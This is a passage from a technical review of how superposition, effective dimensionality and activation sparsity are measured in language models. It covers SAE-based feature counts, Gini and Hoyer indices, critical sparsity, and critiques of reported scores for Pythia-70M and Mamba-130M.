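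In Llama-3.1-8B, activations with a lower effective rank tended to produce SAEs with more dead entries, which never become active. In SAEs with about 33,000 entries, of which 32 were active per token, 90% of the entries were dead for attention outputs at layer 7, compared with 7% for the residual stream at the same layer. The relation is loose, however, since the residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank, but 46% of the entries were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23.

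### Intrinsic dimensions and the mid-depth peak

Nearest-neighbour estimates are far lower than these effective ranks. Mabrok measured the residual stream of six models on about 1,800 tokens from WikiText-103. The table gives the highest value at any layer after the initial embeddings, and the last-layer value for the Levina–Bickel estimator.

| Model | Hidden size | TwoNN, peak | Levina–Bickel, peak | Levina–Bickel, last layer |
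|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

Both studies include GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Their middle layers have effective ranks of 656 and 662, while their highest TwoNN dimensions are 19 and 22. The studies used different texts and samples, but most of the gap is probably because the two methods measure different things. Activations can lie on a surface that has about 20 dimensions locally but curves through hundreds of directions overall.

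Mabrok emphasises that the TwoNN peaks stay between 19 and 22 while the hidden size varies from 768 to 2,048. The small sample makes this hard to interpret. In many dimensions, 1,800 points lie far apart, so the density may change a lot over the distance to the second neighbour. Nearest-neighbour estimates then tend to be too low. Since the samples were about the same size for every model, this bias could make the peaks look more alike than they are. Repeating the measurement with increasing numbers of tokens would test for this bias.

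The rise and fall of effective dimensionality across layers has more support than the exact values. Ansuini and colleagues described it in image classifiers in 2019, and *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) found an early peak in transformers trained on protein sequences. For language models, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found a peak in the intermediate layers that was much smaller on random text and absent in untrained models. This suggests the peak depends on what the model has learned about language, not only on its architecture. Around the same depth, the activations also became more useful for tests of syntax and meaning.

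*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension in models of two sizes. The estimates rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or later layers, and declined towards the output. Checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model showed this pattern from early in training.

Intrinsic dimension tends to peak at middle depths, where Oskin's participation ratio and the entropy measured by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues are low. These results are compatible because massive activations on a few tokens affect the spectrum far more than the neighbour distances. A vector very far from all the others can supply most of the variance, but it contributes only one of the N distance ratios in TwoNN.

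The choice of estimator matters just as much when interpreting a single reported value. If the 0.189 in the 2026 Mamba study is a fraction of the hidden size, it is higher than Oskin's participation ratios in a model of the same width, but much lower than any of Wang and colleagues' effective ranks.

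## Activation sparsity and which activations it is measured on

Activation sparsity is the share of individual activation values that are zero or near zero. Rotating the axes of the activation space can change this share completely but does not change effective dimensionality. For example, a suitable rotation turns a vector with one nonzero coordinate into a vector with 768 small nonzero coordinates. A sparsity score for the residual stream therefore depends on its axes, which are arbitrary.

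Researchers also use the word "sparsity" for two other quantities:

- **Feature sparsity** is how rarely a feature is active across inputs. If "this text is French" is active on 2% of tokens, it is inactive on 98%.
- **Code sparsity** is the share of zeros in an SAE's list of entries z.

Superposition theory depends on feature sparsity, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes sparse features as characteristic of most online text. But feature sparsity depends on the inputs as well as the model. A feature for French text, for example, is rarely active on a mixture of web pages but always active on French novels. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that an attacker can craft inputs that activate combinations of features that never occur in natural data, so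 interference that is manageable on natural inputs can become harmful.

Researchers can measure code sparsity directly, but they also partly choose it when they train the SAE. Shi and colleagues report that Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether an entry is active and how large it is, often reconstruct activations as well as the standard design with about half as many active entries. Both designs describe the same activations, so at least one of the two counts must differ from the number of active features. Training also favours merged entries. With an entry for "French text about dogs", the SAE can represent such text with one active entry instead of separate entries for French and dogs, so the code can have fewer active entries than there are active features.

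### Scores for sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity is the share of values that are exactly zero. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) considers it unsuitable for noisy data, because it treats a tiny value the same as a large one. A common alternative is the share of values with a magnitude below a threshold ε, but this depends on both ε and the scale of the activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but fewer values fall below the threshold.

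Some papers report the percentage of values that are active rather than inactive, and others report the number of nonzero entries. A "sparsity" of 3% could therefore mean that nearly all values are zero or that hardly any are. The Mamba study, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), describes activations with a sparsity of 0.015 as dense, which implies that 0.015 is the share of inactive values.

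The Hoyer index and the Gini index avoid both the threshold and the dependence on scale. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, compares the sum of the absolute values with the vector's length:

Hoyer = (√m − Σ_i |h_i| / √(Σ_i h_i²)) / (√m − 1)

This is 0 if all m entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. For the Gini index, let c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ … ≤ c_m be the magnitudes in increasing order:

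Gini = 1 − 2 Σ_k (c_k / Σ_j c_j) (m − k + ½)/m

If some entries are zero and the rest have equal magnitudes, the Gini index equals the share of zeros. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met all six. Two of the criteria are that adding zeros to a vector should make it sparser and that duplicating every entry should not change its sparsity. Four of the six came from economists' work on unequal wealth.

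Neither index is zero for an ordinary dense vector. For 768 normally distributed entries, the Hoyer index is about 0.21 and the Gini index about 0.41. A single massive activation raises both, even though the other entries are no closer to zero. If one entry is 1,000 times the standard deviation of the other 767, the Hoyer index rises to 0.98 and the Gini index to 0.78. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) cautions that the Hoyer index arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

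### An example with 10,000 features

Suppose a layer represents 10,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is independently active with probability 0.002, has the value 1 when active, and has a random direction of length 1. On average, 20 features are active at once, so 99.8% of the feature values are zero.

The activation vector is then the sum of about 20 directions. Each direction has 768 entries, and almost all of them are nonzero, with a typical size of 1/√768, or 0.036. Each coordinate of the sum is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √(20/768), or 0.16. About 5% of the coordinates lie within 0.01 of zero and 0.5% within 0.001, but practically none are exactly zero.

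| Score | Feature values | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Share exactly zero | 99.8% | 0% |
| Number of nonzero entries | 20 | 768 |
| Gini index | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| Hoyer index | 0.96 | 0.21 |

A layer with a few features that are always active looks just as dense. Suppose it has 20 features whose directions are perpendicular to each other and at random angles to the axes, and whose values are standard normal on every token. Each coordinate is again a sum of 20 contributions and has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the raw activations have the same scores as in the table. This layer has no superposition and no sparse features. Its activations differ from those of the layer with 10,000 features only in how they vary across tokens, since the same 20 directions are active every time.

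Sparse raw activations are also ambiguous, because they can occur with or without superposition. If each of 768 rare features has its own neuron, 99.8% of the activations are zero and no directions overlap. If instead each of 10,000 features activates five randomly chosen neurons out of 768, the layer has superposition, but about 88% of the neurons are still at zero when 20 features are active. A readout that marks a feature as active whenever all five of its neurons are active finds every active feature and wrongly marks fewer than one inactive feature per token on average.

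| | Most raw activations are zero | Almost no raw activation is zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Superposition** | 10,000 rare features, five neurons each | 10,000 rare features, random directions |
| **No superposition** | 768 rare features, one neuron each | 20 constantly active features, perpendicular directions |

Dense raw activations neither confirm nor refute superposition, because the theory requires features to be sparse but does not specify how many coordinates they affect.

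Activation sparsity may be indirectly linked to superposition through the amount of computation a model uses. According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues argued that if only active neurons required computation, a model could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without using more computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token.

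### Exact zeros in ReLU models

Many early measurements come from inside feed-forward (MLP) blocks with a ReLU. The block expands the activation vector into a longer vector of neuron activations, applies the ReLU, and projects the result back to the hidden size. With random weights, about half of the neurons are zero for any given token.

Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that training makes these activations much sparser. In T5-Base, an encoder-decoder language model, the share of nonzero values fell from about 50% to an average of 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a block. Individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

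That average could come from a few neurons that are always active and many that never are. Li and colleagues checked this in the first layer of a trained T5 encoder, using about 410,000 tokens. Around 93.5% of the neurons were active on less than 10% of the tokens, a few were active on about half, and none were inactive on every token. These frequencies don't measure how often individual features are active, because a neuron that responds to ten unrelated features, each active on 1% of tokens, is active on nearly 10%.

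More recent models that square the ReLU's output are also sparse. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted exact zeros in two of them. In Modded-NanoGPT, a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In the pretrained Nemotron-H-8B, it averaged 92.7% over about a million tokens of web text, and ranged from 86.5% to 97.2% in the individual layers the paper lists.

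Li and colleagues report the share of active neurons, while Zhu and colleagues report the share of inactive ones. Expressed as the share of zeros, the figures are 97.3% for T5-Base and 92.7% for Nemotron-H-8B. The models differ more in the number of active neurons, because a feed-forward block in Nemotron-H has 21,504 neurons, of which about 1,560 are active per token. Li and colleagues found that widening T5 reduced the percentage of active neurons but increased their number.

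*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports only the number of nonzero activations in its sparse models. The average is fewer than 30 per layer, but the maximum in a layer is often more than ten times that layer's average. Comparing these counts with the percentages above requires knowing the width of the layer.

Zhu and colleagues measured the high sparsity of Nemotron-H only inside its feed-forward blocks, not in its attention or Mamba blocks. Even the output of each feed-forward block is likely to be nonzero in almost every coordinate, because it is a weighted sum of about 1,560 vectors, one for each active neuron. Measuring after the block's final matrix multiplication instead of before it could therefore change the result from 93% zeros to almost none.

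Sparse neurons do not show that the training data contains sparse features. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on images with random labels, and in every layer fewer than 10% of the neurons were active. Sparsity also appeared when they used random images. They suggest that the training process may cause it, and show in a simplified model that the first training steps tend to lower the activations.

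### Near-zero values in other models

Most recent language models use smooth activation functions, such as GELU or SiLU, which do not set negative inputs to zero. Li and colleagues replaced the GELU in their vision transformer with a ReLU so they could count zeros. This lowered the model's accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. If a model keeps its smooth function, its measured sparsity depends on how small an activation must be to count as zero.

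The table gives the share of outputs whose magnitude is at or below the threshold when inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

| Threshold | No activation function | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 54% | 23% |
| 0.17 | 13% | 57% | 61% |

The share of GELU activations counted as inactive jumps when the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.17, because GELU's output never falls below about −0.17. A threshold of 0.17 therefore counts every negative input as inactive, while a threshold of 0.1 counts many of them as active. The share for ReLU changes much less.

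Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed threshold with a test of how many activation values can be set to zero without much loss of performance. For each activation vector, they kept just enough of the largest entries to make up a chosen share of the total magnitude and set the rest to zero. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance, measured as average accuracy on nine tasks.

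The test was applied to four places in gated feed-forward blocks. Such a block multiplies its input x by two weight matrices. One product passes through the activation function and becomes the gate, and the other is the up-projection. Multiplying the gate and the up-projection coordinate by coordinate gives the intermediate vector, which a final matrix projects back to the hidden size. The table gives critical sparsities for pretrained models.

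| Model | Input | Gate | Up-projection | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 29% | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| Gemma3-27B | 51% | 53% | 42% | 74% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 37% | 28% | 31% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 37% | 43% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54% | 40% | 52% | 66% |

The intermediate vector tolerates the most zeros in every model. In most of them, the gate tolerates fewer zeros than the input, even though the gate is the direct output of the activation function. Critical sparsity generally rises with model size.

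A model can have a critical sparsity of 37% without 37% of its activation values being close to zero. In a vector of normally distributed entries, the smallest 37% hold only about 11% of the total magnitude and 3% of the squared length, so a model might tolerate losing them even if its activations are dense. Comparing each model's activations with such a vector would help show how much of the critical sparsity comes from an unusual concentration of near-zero values.

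Critical sparsity also depends on the task and on later training. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector ranged from 51% on one common-sense test to 83% on another. Instruction tuning raised it from 74% to 84% in Gemma3-27B.

Massive activations can distort this test too. If one entry makes up most of a vector's total magnitude, the rule can discard nearly everything else. In some layers of Gemma3-27B, Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high sparsity in the gates even when the rule was set to keep almost all the magnitude. They attribute this to massive activations so large that the smallest entries are lost in numerical rounding.

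A difference in critical sparsity does not always come with a difference in effective dimensionality. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models had lower effective rank, as a fraction of the vector's size, and tended to have higher critical sparsity. But intermediate vectors tolerated far more zeros than gates did, even though their effective ranks were similar.

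## Counting features per dimension

In the strong case of superposition, a layer with m dimensions has more than m features. Testing for this requires a count that can exceed m. The participation ratio and effective rank of the layer's activations never do, because both are computed from only m eigenvalues.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes an attempt to get round this limit using the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how often SAE entries are active together. The stated reason for abandoning the approach was that the matrix's rank cannot exceed the number of neurons. That is true of any linear function of the activations, but SAE entries pass through a ReLU. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, with p = 0.1, the covariance matrix of the readouts ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) has a participation ratio of 1.98. A spectrum can therefore show more features than dimensions,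 but only after a non-linear decoder has recovered the feature values.

### Packing degree

Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions for superposition, divided by m. It depends on the tolerance ε and on which decoders are allowed. If the two features in one dimension are rare enough, their packing degree is 2 when any decoder is allowed. When the decoder must be linear and ε is below 0.5, no set of features meets both conditions, so the packing degree is 0.

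When features are uncorrelated, linear decoders can accurately recover barely more than one feature per dimension. Their R² values under a linear readout from m dimensions sum to at most m, so at most m/(1 − ε) features can each reach an R² of 1 − ε. At a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the packing degree, or number of features per dimension, is at most about 1.05.

Allowing every possible decoder has the opposite problem, because the packing degree can then grow without limit. For example, one coordinate can store ten binary features if their directions have lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. The activation h is then a whole number from 0 to 1,023 whose binary digits are the feature values, so the packing degree is 10. Real layers have limited precision, and Shi and colleagues point out that width limits capacity only if the precision is also specified. A packing degree is most informative for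 decoders that the model's later layers could plausibly implement.

The number of features a layer can represent also depends on how error is measured. Shi and colleagues review results for readouts that must recover every combination of up to k active features to within a fixed error. A single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as k². A decoder that searches for a sparse set of features to explain h can succeed with a width proportional to k log(n/k). Both allow many more features than dimensions when k is small. These results are consistent with the limit of 1.05 because R² is a much stricter measure for rare features. If a feature has the value 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 otherwise, its variance is about 0.001. A readout with a typical error of 0.1 would detect it easily, but the squared error of 0.01 is ten times the variance, which gives an R² of −9.

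A packing degree of 0 can mean either that a layer stores m features along perpendicular directions, so nothing overlaps, or that no decoder can recover anything from the layer. Calculating the packing degree requires the true feature directions and values, which researchers do not have for a trained language model.

### Effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes a measure that needs only an SAE:

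1. Train an SAE on the layer's activations.
2. Run it on many inputs, add up the magnitudes of each entry's activations, and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry's share p_i.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i.
4. Take the exponential, F = exp(H). This is the number of effective features.
5. Divide F by the number of neurons.

F uses the same formula as effective rank, with shares of SAE activation in place of shares of variance. Because an SAE can have more entries than the layer has neurons, F can exceed the number of neurons. The paper interprets a ratio above 1 as superposition.

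Suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four entries, whose activations add up to 80, 80, 20 and 20. The shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is −2(0.4 log 0.4) − 2(0.1 log 0.1) = 1.19, so F is 3.3 and the ratio is 1.65. The table compares this split with two others.

| Shares | Entropy | F | F per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 1.19 | 3.3 | 1.65 |
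| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.2 | 0.59 |

The last row of the table is a counterexample to the paper's description of F as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. If the four entries are independent features, storing them without interference takes four neurons, no matter how rarely three of them are active. With two neurons, the features must overlap, yet the ratio is only 0.59. The paper bases its interpretation on Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns the length of the messages needed to identify outcomes, not the number of dimensions needed to hold several values at once.

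F can therefore fail to detect superposition among rare features, where superposition is most likely in theory. If one feature accounts for half of the total activation and 10,000 others share the rest equally, F is only 200. In a layer of 768 neurons, the ratio would be 0.26.

The SAE's sparsity penalty can lower the shares of weak features further. For directions of length 1 that do not overlap, the penalty λ|z_i| reduces each active entry by λ/2. With λ = 0.1, entries of 1 and 0.1 become 0.95 and 0.05, and the weaker one's share falls from 9% to 5%. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in a toy model by refitting the sizes of the active entries without the penalty, which raised them by 22.5%. In a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, refitting changed them by 0.05%.

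### Tests in small networks

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* first tests the measure on 100 toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues. Each compresses 20 features into 5 neurons, and feature sparsity ranges from 0.001 to 0.999. The ratio computed from a 40-entry SAE correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed from the toy model's weights.

A high correlation shows that the SAE ranks the models correctly, but its values could still be wrong. If every ratio were twice its true value, the correlation would be the same, and many layers without superposition would score above 1.

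The second test checks whether F keeps growing as the SAE gets larger. It uses a network with 64 hidden neurons that learns three small tasks, each of which is to report whether four particular bits contain an odd number of ones. The SAEs had between 32 and 1,024 entries. With a penalty strength of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the SAE grew, although a strength of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a strength of 0.01, F kept growing, which the paper attributes to feature splitting, where the SAE divides one feature among several entries.

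F can level off and still be wrong, because a penalty that suppresses real features could also stop it from growing. The tasks in this test are simple, which limits how many features are plausible, but no such limit is known for a language model.

On the same tasks, dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, lowered F by up to half. The paper suggests that the network copies each feature across several neurons to protect it, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout can make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. But dropout also lowered the network's accuracy, so F may have fallen partly because the network learned less of the tasks.

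The most informative test of whether 1 is the right threshold uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The test uses two programs, one that reverses a short sequence and one that sorts it. F was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. The reversal model originally had 45 dimensions, which gives a ratio of about 0.3. Compressing the model raised the ratio to 1 but no further. With further compression, F fell along with the number of dimensions, and the model eventually stopped working. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks behaved the same way.

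According to the paper, these programs use their features on nearly every input, so the features are too dense for superposition. The result suggests that F can be close to the true number of features when a network uses a few features about equally. It doesn't show whether F is accurate when the shares are very uneven, as is typical in language models.

F also changed during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. In one network that learned addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply when the network began to solve unseen sums. Across copies of the network saved during training, F had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity. The paper describes all of these applications as preliminary.

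### Effective features in Pythia-70M

The paper used existing SAEs for the language model Pythia-70M, with 32,768 entries each. They cover the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, all of which have 512 coordinates. F was highest for MLP outputs and lowest for attention outputs. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before the end.

The paper gives two values for the peak number of effective features, which occurs at the MLP output labelled layer 1. A figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 per neuron. The main text gives 5,600, out of 21,000 SAE entries that were active at all. The text also gives the ratio as 20 per neuron, but 5,600 features divided by 512 neurons is about 11. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

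Both values are far above 1, but the size of the SAE makes high values easy to reach. An SAE with 32,768 entries for 512 coordinates would score 64 if it used all its entries equally, whatever the layer contained. Interpreting a score of 11 or 20 would require knowing what the same kind of SAE scores on a layer without superposition.

### How the count can rise without superposition

Feature splitting increases F. If an SAE splits one feature for dogs into four entries for different breeds and uses them equally, that feature counts four times. When every feature splits into s equally used entries, the entropy rises by log s and F becomes s times as large. A layer with 512 equally used features along perpendicular directions has no superposition. But if the SAE splits each feature into 11 equally used entries, the ratio is 11, the same as the lower value for Pythia-70M.

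A related problem arises because the SAE's entries cannot be negative. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons and stores 768 independent, normally distributed features along perpendicular directions. An SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly with two entries per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. F is then 1,536 and the ratio is 2. This is a false positive unless one counts the two signs as separate features that share a line.

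F also tests neither condition in the definition of superposition. Its formula includes the SAE's activations but not the SAE's directions, so F cannot show whether features overlap. The formula also omits the reconstruction error, so F cannot show whether the SAE recovers the feature values. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* acknowledges that entries with no role in the model's computation can raise F and that poor reconstruction can lower it.

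The paper uses F only for comparisons, accepting that the absolute count depends on the SAE but arguing that "comparative measurements remain valid" when researchers analyse every network with the same SAE configuration. This is reasonable if the SAE's errors affect all the networks about equally, but an identical configuration does not guarantee that. For example, if one network's activations are c times as large as another's but otherwise the same, a penalty of λ on the larger activations acts like a penalty of λ/c on the smaller ones. The parity tasks showed that changing the penalty can change F a great deal. Rescaling the activations to a common size before training the SAEs would remove this difference.

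Even a valid comparison shows only which network has the higher ratio. It does not show whether either network has more features than dimensions.

### Incomplete training

Overlap between feature directions can also mean that training has not finished. Bal trained toy models with 20 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, he classed about 8% of the features as superposed at 95% sparsity and about 82% at 99% sparsity. After 8,000 steps, none were superposed and the loss was close to zero.

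At high sparsity, each feature appears in few training batches, so the network takes longer to separate the features' directions. Features of real text can be much rarer than one input in a hundred. Some overlap in a language model might be left over from incomplete training, although Bal's experiment does not show how much. Measuring overlap at several points during training would help distinguish this from overlap that would remain after longer training.

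Bal's classification also has a problem, because he scores each feature with a version of feature capacity that has |w_i|² in the numerator instead of |w_i|⁴. The two agree only for directions of length 1. With 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity, every feature scored about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 for superposed features. But the directions had an average squared length of 1.40, and the reconstruction loss was low. Bal treats this as a separate regime that he calls diffuse sharing. Multiplying the score by the squared length gives a standard capacity of about 0.11, so these features would count as superposed under the standard formula. That capacity is also close to the 0.125 each feature would get if they all shared the 20 dimensions equally.

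### Untrained models and random directions

An SAE can find apparently meaningful entries in an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each SAE entry based on texts that activated the entry, and they tested how well the description predicted which tokens activate it. In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well. The gap was larger in the smallest model, Pythia-70M.

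The entries in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks preserve or even amplify. To check this, they removed that structure by giving every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the descriptions then did little better than chance.

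Even in a model with random weights, each token has its own vector and tokens outnumber dimensions, so a high count in a trained model would not show that training produced the superposition. Heap and colleagues did not compute F, but computing it for a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights would give a baseline for the ratios of 11 and 20.

Another control keeps the trained model but restricts what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with two restricted versions in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. One version froze the directions at their random starting values, and the other let each direction move but kept its cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or above.

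The nearly frozen SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones. One design explained 79% of the variance of the activations, compared with 85% without the restriction. In another design, the accuracy of the descriptions was 0.88 instead of 0.90. "Nearly frozen" overstates the restriction, though, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. SAEs with completely frozen directions did worse on some tests. They explained 58% of the variance, and they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. But in one comparison, the best single entry for detecting a concept such as sentiment was 70% accurate with both frozen and learned directions.

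These SAEs also show why the number of live entries is a poor feature count. Only 0.1% of the entries were dead in the ordinary SAEs and 0.5% in those with frozen random directions. Both kinds had 32 entries per dimension, so counting live entries gives about 32 features per dimension whether the directions are learned or random.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active at once on average. To match the data, each SAE had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the feature directions. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

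The results were different when some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore have the right number of entries without finding the right features. For equally common features, an SAE that uses its 3,200 entries equally gives the correct F even if nearly all its directions are wrong.

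Counting matched directions can overestimate how many features an SAE recovers, because an entry can match a feature's direction without becoming active when the feature is present. In Bal's toy model, each of 22 features had an SAE entry with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The matching entry never became active when its feature was present for 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 in a poorly trained one. One cause is that some features form pairs with opposite directions. When sign is ignored, a single entry matches both features in a pair, but it becomes active for only one of them.

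### Adversarial training

Feature counts have also led to conflicting conclusions about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* found that, in synthetic settings, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to these inputs. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that adversarial training, which trains a network on such inputs, would reduce superposition.

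*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested this prediction on image classifiers. Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten. Wide networks tended to gain effective features, and narrow ones tended to lose them. The paper concludes that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it drop features. All the SAEs in these experiments used the same penalty strength, so changes in activation scale could account for part of the effect.

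By contrast, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found less superposition after adversarial training at all four sparsity levels tested. Elimadi used toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions and measured superposition as the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions, divided by the number of dimensions. In one experiment, he multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weakened features.

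The design of that experiment makes this outcome likely. The attack's size was 10% of the average input length, or about 1.3 at 80% sparsity, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2. An attack could easily swamp them, and leaving them out barely hurt the model's performance. With five features per dimension, Elimadi's models also had no spare capacity, so the drop fits the pattern that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found in narrow networks.

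## The scores reported for Mamba-130M

Mamba is a language model that reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size, so the computation needed for each new token does not grow with the length of the text, unlike in a transformer. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues mainly study a bottleneck in layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M. They try to relieve it by multiplying selected activations by a constant and by redesigning the model.

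Mohan and colleagues report three superposition scores in a short passage of an appendix. The mean interference score is 0.58, which they call mild superposition, in which features partly overlap but are not severely entangled. The effective dimensionality is 0.189, which they describe as much lower than the hidden size of 768. They infer from this that Mamba reuses a limited set of dimensions to encode more features, and that this compression supports the superposition hypothesis. The activation sparsity is 0.015, which they take to mean that the activations are dense.

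The appendix contains no formula for interference or effective dimensionality, and Mohan and colleagues do not say which vectors they compare to compute the interference score. They describe the analysis as covering individual layers but give one value for each score, which could be from a single layer or an average over all 24. The caption of the accompanying figure is only "Polysemanticity in Mamba". They also give no baseline, such as random directions, an untrained copy of Mamba, or GPT-2 Small, although they use GPT-2 Small for comparison in several other analyses. They name a code repository, and the code for these three scores would settle most of these questions.

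Without a baseline, the verbal descriptions of the scores have little basis. The superposition is described as mild, but a summary table in the same appendix calls it "moderate". The passage on superposition concludes that Mamba uses its dimensions efficiently, while the next appendix describes the model's capacity as underutilized.

### Converting 0.189 into dimensions

The participation ratio, the effective rank and the 90 percent count are all at least 1. If 0.189 is one of these measures, it must be a fraction, most likely of the hidden size of 768, which would mean about 145 dimensions. The fraction should be compared with 1, not with 768, because a layer that used all 768 dimensions equally would score 1.

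The same paper reports effective ranks of 5.85 to 7.59, with the highest value at layer 20. These values cannot come from the same activations as a participation ratio of 145, because the effective rank is never smaller than the participation ratio of the same spectrum. They could be consistent with a 90 percent count of 145, meaning that 145 directions are needed to reach 90% of the variance. For example, if two directions share 87.7% of the variance equally and the other 766 share the rest equally, the 90 percent count is 146 and the effective rank is 6.0. With three large directions instead of two, the count is 147 and the effective rank is 8.6.

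A more likely explanation is that the effective ranks describe the model's weights. Mohan and colleagues obtain them with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which splits a model's weights into a sum of components, only a few of which matter for any one input. They list effective rank among SPD's parameter-level metrics, although they also describe it as the "dimensional utilization of the representation space".

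Their analysis of the weights treats each weight matrix or vector as one item and sorts 228 items, about ten per layer, into five groups. If the effective rank measures how evenly some quantity is spread over a layer's items, it cannot exceed about 10, and 7.59 would be a high value.

The paper also gives an entropy for each of these layers, but the effective ranks are not the exponentials of those entropies. At layer 20 the entropy is 1.19, which would give an effective rank of 3.3, but the paper reports 7.59. For the last two layers the entropy is 0.70, which would give 2.0 instead of the reported 6.43. The two columns must therefore use different distributions or different definitions.

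The sparsity figures vary even more, again because they describe different things.

| Reported figure | What it describes | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity, 0.015 | A layer's activations | About 12 of 768 values near zero |
| Dictionary sparsity, 98.12% | Codes over 512 learned entries | About 10 entries active at a time |
| Gini-based sparsity, 60% in early layers and 15% in late ones | How unequally variance is divided among activations | No count of inactive values |

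A layer with dense activations can have a sparse code, as in the earlier example with 10,000 features. A sparsity of 0.015 is also unremarkable. If a vector's entries are normally distributed, 1.5% of them lie within 0.019 standard deviations of zero, so a small threshold would produce this score for almost any dense layer. The 98.12% depends partly on the penalty the researchers chose for active entries.

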